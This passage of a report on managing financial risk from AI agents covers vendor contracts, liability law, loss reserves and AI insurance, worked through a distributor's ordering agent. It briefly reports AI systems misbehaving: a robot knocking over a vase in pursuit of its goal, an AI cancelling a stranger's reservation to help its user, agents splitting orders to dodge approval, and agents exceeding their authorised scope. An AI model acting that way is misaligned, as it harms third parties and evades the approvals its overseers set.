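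OpenAI's promise of notice did not cover an update that left every function in place but made an agent more willing to split orders. A customer that did receive a notice had only five business days to decide whether to end the agreement. The distributor places about 1,370 orders a day. If it ran the new version alongside the old one on live orders for a week, it would test about 9,600 orders and expect to find two errors, too few to tell whether the error rate had doubled. It could test faster by replaying old orders, if it had kept the records and set up the test in advance.

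Audit rights are the least developed. The independent adviser at Sizewell C checks the company's cost forecasts, but the reports OpenAI offered cover security controls, not how often a model makes mistakes. Anthropic's general terms require the customer to answer reasonable requests for information about its use, but give the customer no matching right to inspect the model. So the distributor can't easily check that a vendor has installed the $20,000 safeguard. It could ask for a right to test each new version before using it, which would reveal more about its own risk than a security report. A large customer has the best chance of getting such a clause, which could go in the order form. In OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the order form took priority over the general terms.

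### Who decides what the contract leaves out

However hard the distributor bargains, its contract can't list everything an agent might do. Economists call such a contract incomplete. The parties may fail to foresee an event, find it too expensive to write down, or describe it in a way that no court could verify. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that in the cases left out, the owner of an asset may do anything with it that the contract does not rule out, which they called the residual right of control. Hart and John Moore extended the theory in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990).

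Control matters even if the parties can renegotiate, because it affects what each is willing to invest beforehand. Suppose the distributor could spend $600,000 rebuilding its ordering system around one version of a model, and would gain $1 million if that version stayed available. Once the distributor had spent the money, the developer could threaten to retire the version. If they then agreed to split the $1 million equally, the distributor would get $500,000 and lose $100,000. Foreseeing this, it wouldn't invest, even though the project would create $400,000 of value. If it owned a copy of the model, it could go ahead.

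The example exaggerates the risk when several developers sell similar models. A distributor that can move to another model for $50,000 won't pay much more than that to keep the old one. The risk is larger for a company that has built its product around features that only one developer offers.

Today's terms leave most of the important decisions with the developer. Anthropic can end the agreement for any reason, or change its terms, with 30 days' notice. The customer keeps some control because it can switch the agent off and decide what the agent may do. Neither side has to consult the other about an ongoing failure. At Sizewell C, by contrast, the parties agreed that the Secretary of State would decide what happens if spending exceeds £47.7 billion, without trying to list every cause of an overrun. The distributor and its vendor could likewise name a person with authority to stop the agent,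 whatever has gone wrong.

These contracts are less incomplete about money than they seem, because a cap applies to losses that nobody foresaw as well as to familiar ones. The distributor knows that the vendor will pay no more than $400,000 for its next severe failure, even though it may not know what that failure will be.

### An AI system's objective as a contract

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield applied the same theory to AI systems in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). A designer who gives a system an objective, like an employer who writes a contract, can't specify in advance what should be done in every situation, and so uses a simplified goal. The system may then pursue that goal in ways the designer would not have approved.

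One example from Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield is a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its objective doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract also didn't mention vases would walk around it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the worker can do this because human contracts rely on much that isn't in the document, since people know what their community expects and courts read unstated duties into agreements. They conclude that AI systems will need some way to fill gaps with the same shared norms.

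Developers train today's models on vast amounts of human writing, so the models have far more information about such norms than the robot with the boxes. The distributor's agent could probably explain why a buyer shouldn't split an $80,000 order to avoid a manager's approval. That weakens the comparison, but an agent that can explain a norm can still break it. Few people would need a written rule against cancelling a stranger's reservation to jump a waiting list, but the National Law Review describes an AI system that did this to help its user.

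A human buyer who cheats may lose a job, a reputation or a lawsuit. An AI system has no money, so nobody can usefully sue it, and it can't post a bond, a sum it would forfeit for bad behaviour. The distributor could demand a bond from the vendor, but the threat of losing that money would influence the vendor's managers. It would change the AI system's conduct only if they redesigned the system.

For people who suffer a loss, the difference between an employee and an AI agent is smaller. When an employee injures someone at work, the injured person usually sues the employer, which has more money. Courts can also hold a company liable for what its AI system does. In the case over its chatbot's false statement, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay. But a company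 that replaces an employee with an agent loses a worker who has personal reasons to be careful.

### People outside the contract

A contract binds only the parties that agree to it. Suppose the distributor's chatbot recommends the wrong valve for a gas heater, and a tenant breathes the fumes and falls ill. The tenant never accepted anyone's liability cap, so the cap does not limit the tenant's claim. The tenant also can't rely on promises in the contract, since OpenAI's May 2025 agreement expressly gave outsiders no rights. For the same reason, outsiders generally can't enforce a developer's promise to pause.

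The tenant must rely on liability law instead. In a negligence claim, the tenant must usually prove that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. That is hard when several companies each control part of the system. The National Law Review warns that the developer, the firm that tested the model and the deployer may all blame one another. Negligence law also gives little help to people who lose only money. A supplier that goes bankrupt because an agent stopped ordering from it would probably have no claim unless it had a contract.

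Product liability is easier for the injured person, who must prove that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In the United States, courts are still deciding. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI. The European Union has settled the general question with its new Product Liability Directive, which defines software, including AI systems, as a product.

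The Directive entered into force in December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. The Directive makes several changes that matter for AI:

- An injured person can sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the whole product. If the maker is outside the EU, the person can sue its importer or authorised representative.
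- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.
- If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, once the injured person shows that this is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.
- A company can be liable for defects that its own later updates introduce.

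No company can use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the Directive. But the Directive covers only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property and data that people use solely for work. The distributor can't use the Directive to recover any of its $5 million, and a business can't use it to claim for a machine that broke because of the chatbot's advice.

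The tenant's own case is uncertain. The Directive's preamble states that information is not a product, so the developer could argue that the chatbot gave bad information, like a book with a mistake in it. The tenant could reply that the software itself was defective because it produced dangerous advice. Companies also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence. Where the Directive doesn't apply, the tenant must rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

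If the tenant wins against the developer, the developer could use a clause like OpenAI's to demand the money back from the distributor, because the claim concerned an application the distributor had built. Liability law determines who must pay the tenant, but the contract can shift that cost to someone else. Neither helps much if the company that ends up with the bill is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay.

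## How much loss to keep and how large a reserve to hold

A company pays for any losses its contracts and insurance don't cover. If the distributor is uninsured and recovers $400,000 from its vendor after a severe failure, it still has to pay $4.6 million itself. A company can decide beforehand which losses to keep and how much money to hold for them. Large projects have a standard method for sizing this reserve.

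### Listing and simulating risks

A project team starts by listing the risks and estimating the probability and cost of each. Suppose the distributor listed three risks when it installed its agent: a 50% chance that its stock records would need $100,000 of cleaning, a 20% chance that its payment system would need $200,000 of changes, and a 10% chance that a late start would cost $300,000. The total expected cost was $120,000.

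If the three risks are independent, they can combine in eight ways, from none happening (36%) to all three happening (1%). The total comes to $100,000 or less in 72% of cases, $200,000 or less in 81%, and $300,000 or less in 94%. To be 80% sure of having enough, the distributor would set aside $200,000. This is its contingency reserve, the money for risks it has listed and estimated.

A real project may have hundreds of risks, each with a range of possible costs. To estimate the total, a computer picks a random outcome for each risk, adds up the costs, and repeats this thousands of times. The team then chooses a percentile of the totals. The two cost figures in Sizewell C's licence are roughly the 50th and 90th percentiles.

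The simulation understates bad outcomes if it treats risks as independent when they share a cause. Messy stock records, for example, also make a late start more likely. The simulation also leaves out risks that nobody listed. To cover those, projects add a management reserve, often a fixed percentage of the budget set mostly by custom. The project manager usually can't spend it without approval from senior management.

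### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference-class forecasting predicts a project's cost from the record of similar projects. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that planners focus on the details of their own project and overlook how similar ones turned out, which makes them too optimistic. Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor at Oxford, developed a procedure to correct this. The forecaster collects finished projects of the same type, works out how far each exceeded its budget, and adds the overrun at the chosen percentile to the new estimate.

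British government guidance that Flyvbjerg helped to write in 2004 added 40% to a railway's estimated cost to give it a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% to give it an 80% chance.

Overruns on past projects include the cost of surprises, so they can also help size the management reserve. If the railway's listed risks come to £20 million at the 80th percentile and an estimate based on past overruns comes to £57 million, the £37 million difference is a reasonable allowance for what the team has missed or underestimated.

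How much loss to keep and how large a reserve to hold both depend heavily on the type of project. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner give average cost overruns of 120% for nuclear power stations, 73% for IT projects and 1% for solar power.

Averages are a poor guide to IT projects in particular. In a 2011 article for Harvard Business Review, Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 IT projects and found an average overrun of 27%, but one project in six overran by 200% on average. On those figures, the rest must together have cost slightly less than planned. A manager who had run five such projects would have about a 40% chance of having seen no extreme overruns, and might conclude that IT budgets were fairly reliable.

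Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) used a larger sample of 5,392 projects in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* and found that the overruns followed a power law, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. They suggest this happens because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a problem in one part spreads. An AI agent connected to stock records, suppliers and payments has similar dependencies. However, these overruns came from building systems, while the distributor's losses come from running one. The findings are a reason to expect some extreme losses, but the distributor can't use them to estimate how large its own will be.

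### The distributor's reserve

The distributor's routine errors cost $300,000 in an average year, with a standard deviation of $30,000. The severe failure adds $5 million in 2% of years. The table shows the reserve the distributor would need to cover its total loss at different confidence levels.

| Chance that the reserve covers the year's losses | Reserve needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | $356,000 |
| 97% | $370,000 |
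| 99% | $5.3 million |

A reserve at the 95th percentile may fall short in 5% of years. Severe failures occur in 2% of years and exceed the reserve each time, so it can fall short in only another 3%. It therefore has to cover about 96.9% of the years without a severe failure. That requires $356,000, which is 1.87 standard deviations above the average. In a year with a severe failure, the distributor needs about $5.3 million, fifteen times as much.

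A percentile reserve doesn't depend on the size of any event rarer than its cut-off, so the 95% figure would stay at $356,000 even if the severe failure cost $50 million, or enough to close the company. One remedy is to calculate the average loss in the worst 5% of years, which is about $2.3 million here and would be about $20 million with a $50 million failure. This average helps managers see the risk of the rare event, although a reserve of $2.3 million still wouldn't cover it.

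The distributor should keep its routine losses, because they are easy to predict and an insurer would charge the same $300,000 plus its own expenses and profit. Keeping the risk of a severe failure is expensive, because the distributor would have to hold $5 million in reserve. At 6 cents a year per dollar, the rate used earlier for an insurer's capital, that reserve would cost $300,000 a year, three times the expected loss from a severe failure.

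For the insurer with 1,000 clients, the same cost was about $3,300 per client if losses were independent, but nearly $300,000 per client if half the risk came from one shared model. Insurance therefore saves the distributor a lot on failures specific to its own business, but very little on the failure of a model that everyone uses.

The distributor also has to consider how much it can afford to lose. Suppose it could lose $1.5 million in a year and still pay its suppliers and its bank. After setting aside $356,000 for routine errors, it has about $1.1 million left, so it could accept a $1 million retention on a policy for the severe failure. In years without that failure, the same $1.1 million can serve as its management reserve. No simulation can show whether this reserve would cover failures that nobody has listed, but limits on the agent's spending would help keep losses within it because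 they work whatever the cause.

### Losses with no typical size

The example has so far given the severe failure a fixed cost, but real losses vary. A common model for large losses is the Pareto distribution, a type of power law:

P(L > x) = (x₀/x)^a, for x of at least x₀

The left side is the probability that a loss L exceeds x. The smallest loss in the model is x₀, and the exponent a determines how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. In the table, x₀ is $1 million.

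| a | Chance of more than $10 million | Chance of more than $100 million | Average loss | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1.5 million | Finite |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | $2 million | Infinite |
| 1.25 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 316 | $5 million | Infinite |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | Infinite | Infinite |

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is infinite when a is 2 or less. The average is also infinite when a is 1 or less. When a is 1, losses between $1 million and $10 million contribute about $2.3 million to the average. Losses between $10 million and $100 million contribute the same amount, as does every further tenfold range, so the sum grows without limit.

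A company's assets or an insurance policy's limit caps the payment for any loss. Below that cap, the average recorded loss tends to keep rising as the record gets longer, because a single new loss can outweigh all the earlier ones.

Heavy tails also weaken pooling. If losses have a finite variance, an insurer that takes on four times as many independent clients halves the typical gap between actual and expected losses, as a share of expected losses. When the tail index a is 1.25, it needs about 32 times as many clients to do the same. When a is 1 or less, adding clients doesn't help.

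Suppose the distributor's severe failures follow this distribution with a equal to 1.25. They still cost $5 million on average and $100,000 a year in expectation, but more than half cost under $1.8 million. A group of 1,000 such distributors would have about 20 severe failures a year. There is an 82% chance that none of the 20 is among the costliest 1% of such failures, which account for about 40% of the total cost in the long run. In records without one of these, the average loss is about $3 million, so an insurer or a company relying on them would probably set aside too little.

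The 20 losses would also be too few to show the shape of the tail. About 95% of the time, the standard estimate of a from them would fall between about 0.8 and 2.0. At 0.8 the average loss is infinite, while just above 2.0 even the variance is finite.

No one knows whether AI losses follow a Pareto distribution. The examples CSIS cites range from C$812 to $1.5 billion, which would fit a heavy tail, but they are different kinds of loss and CSIS picked them because they were notable. Given the record of IT projects, it is safer to assume a heavy tail until there is evidence against one.

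### Which systems count as similar

A railway planner can consult records from decades of finished railways, but a company that installs a new AI model may replace it within months, before it has a useful record of losses. In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that new models could arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

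Some insurers avoid the problem by covering one model at a time. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes policies that apply only to a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. The insurer then knows what it is covering, but a new model still has no history. Insurers often use simulation tests to estimate how likely errors are, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

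The distributor should probably use different reference classes to estimate how often failures happen and how much they cost. How often errors happen depends largely on the model, so the distributor should estimate this mainly from tests of the current version. How much an error costs depends more on what the agent may buy, how quickly someone can cancel an order, and what the distributor owes its customers. A new model changes these factors much less, so older records, including those of human buyers and ordinary software, remain useful for estimating cost.

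The distributor can still learn something about frequency from the old version. Suppose that version made 100 errors in 500,000 orders, and the new one makes 16 in a trial of 50,000. If the error rate had not changed, a trial of this size would produce 16 or more errors only about 5% of the time. The forecast depends on how much weight the distributor gives to the old record.

| Weight given to the old version's record | Errors expected in a year | Expected cost |
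|---|---|---|
| Full | 105 | $316,000 |
| One tenth, equal to the new trial | 130 | $390,000 |
| None | 160 | $480,000 |

How much weight to give the old record relative to the trial is a judgement, but the distributor can check it against earlier updates. If past updates barely changed the error rate, the old record deserves more weight. If they often doubled or halved it, the distributor should rely on the trial. Holding the larger reserve would cost little here, so the distributor should also do that until it has enough live orders to estimate the new error rate reliably.

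None of this works for the severe failure, which a trial will probably never produce. The closest reference class may be automated systems with authority to spend money. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty software flooded the stock market with unintended orders for about 45 minutes. Knight's software traded far more money than the distributor's agent can, so the distributor should scale that figure to its own spending limits.

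### How AI developers carry their own losses

Large companies often cover their own losses through a captive, an insurer they own. The parent company pays premiums to the captive, which invests them and pays claims. Oil and gas companies pioneered captives about fifty years ago for losses that were hard to insure, such as oil spills. According to Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, more than 6,000 captives now collect about $240 billion a year in premiums, nearly a fifth more than two years earlier.

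Naik quotes Michael Serricchio of the insurance broker Marsh, who expects "explosive growth" as companies use captives for the risks of AI data centres. Marsh has a business in captives, and Serricchio gave no details of individual companies. His forecast concerns construction, property and liability at data centres, and gives little information about losses from what AI models do.

A captive that insures only its parent keeps the loss within the same group of companies, so it works much like a reserve with more formal rules. It needs enough money from the start. If the distributor paid its captive the expected cost of the severe failure, $100,000 a year, the fund would take 50 years to reach $5 million, ignoring interest. The failure would have a 64% chance of happening first.

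In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits (Criddle and Harris, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, 2025). OpenAI said it had no captive insurer at the time. People familiar with OpenAI's policy told the newspaper that the company had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025). Another person said the figure was much lower, but all agreed that it fell far short of the possible claims. OpenAI could draw on roughly $60 billion of investors' money, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

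Anthropic's copyright settlement shows how hard such losses are to estimate, even after a lawsuit has begun. Authors sued over pirated copies of their books. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) explains that US law allowed damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, and more if the infringement was wilful. For about 500,000 works, that is $375 million to $15 billion before any increase for wilfulness. Anthropic settled for about $3,000 a work, or $1.5 billion.

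Anthropic paid $300 million of this settlement in 2025 and recorded the remaining $1.2 billion as a liability at the end of June 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. That liability is a debt Anthropic has already agreed to pay, so it doesn't cover other claims. Music publishers, Canadian news organisations and others are also suing, and the filing gives no total for what those cases might cost.

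CursDeGuvernare's *Prospectul de listare a Anthropic conține peste 90 de pagini* reports that, according to the filing, insurance did not cover the whole settlement, although Econofact notes that Anthropic's own share is unclear. Anthropic has also kept some risks with no fixed maximum, because some of its agreements with outside testers and customers contain uncapped indemnities. Its general terms limit what it owes most customers to a year's fees.

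Anthropic could pay for another settlement the size of its $1.5 billion one. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes the filing as showing $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so a settlement of that size would take about 1% of the total. But Anthropic holds this money to run and expand its business, and has not set it aside for claims. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, the company must pay about $450 billion for computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Its revenue will cover part of that, but a large claim could arrive just as revenue fell, particularly if the same model failure caused both.

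Developers keep so much risk partly because insurers don't sell enough cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, about a thirtieth of Anthropic's settlement.

Self-insurance gives a developer a reason to be careful, because the developer pays for its own mistakes. That reason weakens for losses larger than the company could pay. A developer with $130 billion loses no more from a $500 billion disaster than from a $130 billion one. A captive insurer doesn't change this, because its money comes from the developer that owns it. This is one reason Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, would bar developers from using their own captives to meet an insurance requirement.

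## Buying cover and reading the policy

The distributor can afford to lose about $1 million in a severe failure and wants an insurer to pay the rest. Before it asks for quotes, it should read the policies it already has, because some may provide silent cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is silent, according to Hindustan Times. Trout and colleagues write that insurers have mostly not priced the risk of AI agents into those policies.

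Cyber insurance went through a similar stage. After the NotPetya attack in 2017, insurers realised they might have to pay for cyberattacks under policies that didn't mention them. Lloyd's of London then required insurers in its market to explicitly cover or exclude cyber losses, and by 2020 the requirement applied to all property reinsurance treaties. Leung and colleagues see AI insurance splitting in the same way, into policies that explicitly cover AI losses and policies that exclude them.

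### What existing policies may cover

A company usually holds several policies, each for a different kind of loss. The table shows which policies might cover some AI failures. It is based partly on examples in two law firms' guides for policyholders, Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* and Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*.

| Policy | What it mainly pays for | AI failure it might cover |
|---|---|---|
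| General liability | Outsiders' claims for injury, property damage or defamation | A chatbot's wrong advice breaks a customer's machine |
| Cyber | Hacks, data breaches and some outages | An attacker tricks an agent into sending out customer data |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' losses from faulty technology or services | A vendor's faulty agent costs its client money |
| Directors and officers | Claims against managers | Shareholders sue over poor supervision of an agent |
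| Employment practices | Claims by staff and job applicants | A hiring tool discriminates |

Which policy applies depends largely on what the claimant alleges, so two claims over the same AI system can fall under different policies, or under none. Fenwick calls this classification risk.

The distributor's $5 million ordering failure fits none of these policies well. General liability insurance covers claims made by other people, but this is the distributor's own loss. A cyber policy usually pays only after a security incident or an outage, and the agent was working normally when it bought too many heaters. One commercial property firm tried to have its AI agent covered as an ordinary employee but had to buy a special policy instead, according to a specialist insurer quoted by Newsmax.

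Insurers can also dispute claims that seem to be covered. According to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, they may argue that the harm was no accident because the company chose to use AI, that an exclusion for professional services applies, or that a cyber policy covers attacks but not bad answers.

The vendor's insurance could help too. Newsmax reports that the broker Founder Shield arranges professional services policies that cover losses AI causes to the policyholder's clients. For an extra charge, the policies can cover losses from an AI system ordering too much stock. But a liability policy pays only what its holder owes. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at $400,000, the distributor will get no more than that, even if the vendor has a $10 million policy.

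### What the 2026 exclusions remove

Many US insurers use standard forms from Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO). In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. All three define it as a machine-learning system that can "create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big I, a trade association for insurance agents. W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, wrote a broader exclusion in 2025.

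| Exclusion | Policy it changes | What it removes if AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Injury and property damage |
| Berkley's absolute exclusion | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, fiduciary liability | Nearly any claim connected with AI |

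"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some copyright claims. For example, AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that the solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking more than $110 million from Google. The company says Google's AI search summary invented a state lawsuit against it and drove away customers. A general liability policy with either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would probably not cover such a claim.

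The difference between CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 matters more to the distributor. If its chatbot recommends the wrong part and a customer's machine breaks, CG 40 47 removes the cover, while CG 40 48 leaves it in place. CG 35 08 applies to a separate policy for goods a company has sold and work it has finished, so it could matter if the distributor sold heaters whose AI controls caused a fire.

Berkley's exclusion applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI by anyone. According to Insurance Journal, it also applies to a failure to recognise content that someone else made with AI, and to the policyholder's own AI procedures. The exclusion's definition of AI, which Jones Day quotes, includes systems that produce "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", which would seem to include an ordinary spam filter. If shareholders sued the distributor's directors for giving the agent too much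 freedom, a policy with this exclusion would probably not cover the claim.

The ISO exclusions remove coverage for losses "arising out of" generative AI. National Law Review warns that the phrase is broader than most business people expect, since the insurer doesn't have to show that AI was the only cause. Jones Day says, however, that courts read exclusions narrowly and give words their ordinary meaning. That should help a company whose employee used a chatbot to polish a letter. It would help the distributor less, because its chatbot's wrong answer was not an incidental use of AI. Insurance Journal reports that no leading court case has yet tested the new exclusions.

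Insurers have a reasonable case for using AI exclusions. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, argues that underwriters who cannot exclude a risk they don't understand may refuse to insure the client. For a company that uses little AI, a general liability policy with an AI exclusion is much better than no policy.

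Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes broad AI exclusions. In October 2026, its brokerage head, Nick Studer, wrote to leading insurers that such exclusions would cause more disputes, and that Marsh would advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. His reason is that AI will be "impossible to unbundle" from the other causes of a loss (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh represents the buyers, so it has an interest in this argument, but the problem is real. If a warehouse worker follows an AI-written instruction and drops a crate on a visitor, the insurer and the company could argue for months over whether the worker or the AI caused the injury.

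### How far insurers have adopted them

Many insurers can now use the exclusions, but no one seems to know how many policies contain them. An insurer usually files a form with state regulators before using it, and may then add it to some clients' policies or to none.

Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI damages from general liability policies, and regulators approved over 80% of the requests, according to The Information (cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*). AIG also has the option to exclude AI damages. Its spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, and AI Central reports that the company told the Illinois regulator it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately.

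Other figures are weaker evidence of adoption than they appear. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that 38% of more than 40,000 forms insurers filed between January and late April were exclusions. Generative AI was a major topic, but the 38% includes exclusions of every kind. Before the AI exclusion forms came out, George Lewin-Smith of the AI insurer Testudo predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. Testudo stands to benefit from such exclusions because it sells cover to companies that lose it elsewhere. By mid-2026, Lam still didn't know how many insurers had adopted the forms.

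Cyber insurers have been slower to exclude AI. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported in August 2026 that most were clarifying their existing wording instead. In late 2026, *When AI Goes Rogue*, an analysis by the London law firm Stewarts, said that exclusions that would deny cyber cover to the victim of an AI agent's attack were not yet widely adopted. This could change, since Verisk is considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents.

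Fenwick warns that insurers narrow cover for AI through revised definitions, application questions and changes to the main policy form, as well as through separate AI exclusions. When the distributor renews a policy, it should therefore compare the whole document with last year's and ask about every form with a new date. If the distributor finds an AI exclusion, it can follow Jones Day's suggestion and ask the insurer to replace "arising out of" with narrower words, or to keep cover for incidental uses of AI and for ordinary negligence. A large buyer with a good claims record is more likely to get these changes.

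### Policies that name AI

If the old policies leave a gap, the distributor can look for affirmative cover. Aon warns in TechInformed that insurers will take on only a limited amount of this risk. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) adds that many AI policies may overlap with older ones, so a buyer could pay twice for the same cover.

These products differ widely between sellers. Munich Re's aiSure began as a guarantee of a model's performance. Armilla arranges liability insurance on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines cover with a safety standard it wrote for AI agents. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, will sell a policy for small and medium-sized US businesses from 1 January 2027.

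| Product | What sets off payment | Whose losses it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | A model performs worse than an agreed standard | Developers and companies that use AI | A measurable standard |
| Armilla | A claim over a wrong output, an agent's failure, a data leak or a breach of AI rules | Mainly outsiders' claims against the company | Testing before cover and a review of risk management |
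| AIUC | An agent causes harm, for example by leaking data | Vendors and their customers | An audit against AIUC's standard |
| Cowbell | An "AI Incident" | The company's own losses and outsiders' claims | A review of monitoring, the agent's authority and controls |

Munich Re offers limits of up to $50 million. Armilla AI (2026) announced a limit of $25 million per organisation in January 2026, and it declines some business, including medical diagnosis and mental health apps. A buyer would have to ask AIUC and Cowbell for their limits. AIUC's founders told Fortune (2025) that the company sets its price according to how safe the system appears in tests.

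Cowbell's definition of an AI Incident is unusually broad. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), it includes an AI tool exceeding its authorised scope, acting without a required approval, giving inaccurate answers or becoming less accurate through drift. The policy can then cover the cost of investigating the failure and correcting wrong answers, certain lost funds, and the usage charges of an agent stuck in a loop.

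But the distributor is probably too big for this policy. It may also be too big for Cowbell's cyber policy for larger companies, which names AI-related incidents and has limits of up to $10 million. Cowbell (2026) designed that policy for companies with revenue between $250 million and $1 billion, and the distributor spends $1 billion a year on orders alone.

Cowbell sells both policies on a "non-admitted" basis. A non-admitted insurer doesn't need the state to approve its policy wording or prices, but the state's guarantee fund generally won't pay claims if the insurer fails. Insurers commonly cover new risks this way, but it gives the buyer more reason to read the contract and check the insurer's finances.

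These descriptions come mostly from the sellers, so the contracts may be narrower, and even a clear contract is little guide to how an insurer handles claims. There is little evidence on claims. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, spoke in October 2026 of "very limited claim activity to date". *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change*, from Business Insurance, describes a survey in which one in five insurance respondents said that a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year. Just over half of those losses were fully covered. That is mildly encouraging, but the result is self-reported, and there is no separate figure for policies that name AI.

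### What the cover should cost

Suppose an insurer offers the distributor a $5 million limit with a $250,000 retention. It would pay $4.75 million after the severe failure, which has a 2% chance of happening each year, so its expected payment is:

0.02 × ($5,000,000 − $250,000) = $95,000 a year

If the insurer plans to spend 65% of its premiums on claims, it must charge $95,000 ÷ 0.65, or about $146,000, which is 2.9% of the limit. The other $51,000 covers expenses, profit and capital.

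Trout gives premiums of 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit for cyber insurance and 0.3% to 3% for technology errors and omissions. The table applies these rates to a $5 million limit. The last column shows how rare a $5 million loss would have to be for each premium to be high enough, assuming the same retention, the same 65% and no smaller claims.

| Price | Annual premium | Chance of the loss each year |
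|---|---|---|
| Cyber, lowest | $2,500 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Cyber, highest | $25,000 | 1 in 290 |
| Technology errors, lowest | $15,000 | 1 in 490 |
| Technology errors, highest | $150,000 | 1 in 49 |
| The distributor's policy | $146,000 | 1 in 50 |

The distributor's policy would cost nearly six times as much as the most expensive cyber cover, and about as much as the most expensive cover for technology errors. This is why silent cover worries insurers. If a cyber policy costing $25,000 also covered the agent's severe failure, the insurer would expect to lose $70,000 a year on it before paying any claims for hacks. Piers Tuggey, head of cyber at the insurer Chaucer, gives this reason for keeping AI losses out of his company's cyber policies. Chaucer and Armilla (2026) sell a package that covers AI losses under a separate policy with its own limit, and sets rules in advance for dividing losses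 that involve both AI and cyber risks.

The price depends heavily on the 2% chance, which nobody can measure well. An insurer that thought the chance was 4% would charge about $292,000. The two sides can narrow the gap with evidence. For example, the distributor could show that its payment system stops the agent from spending more than $500,000 a day.

The distributor can afford to bear more of the loss itself, so a higher retention would be a better buy. If it kept the first $1 million of the loss, the insurer's expected payment would fall to $80,000 and the premium to about $123,000. The distributor would save $23,000 a year in premium and take on a 2% chance of paying another $750,000, an average cost of $15,000 a year.

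The $146,000 premium includes $51,000 for expenses, profit and capital, which is enough only if the insurer's losses are mostly independent. In the earlier example of a shared model, capital alone cost nearly $300,000 per client. An insurer that charges $146,000 has therefore limited its losses from a shared failure, found cheaper capital, or not counted the cost. The distributor should check the policy for an exclusion or a low sublimit (a cap on one kind of loss within the overall limit) for failures at an outside AI provider. If the policy has neither, the distributor should ask how the insurer would pay all its clients at once.

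### Testing the wording against real failures

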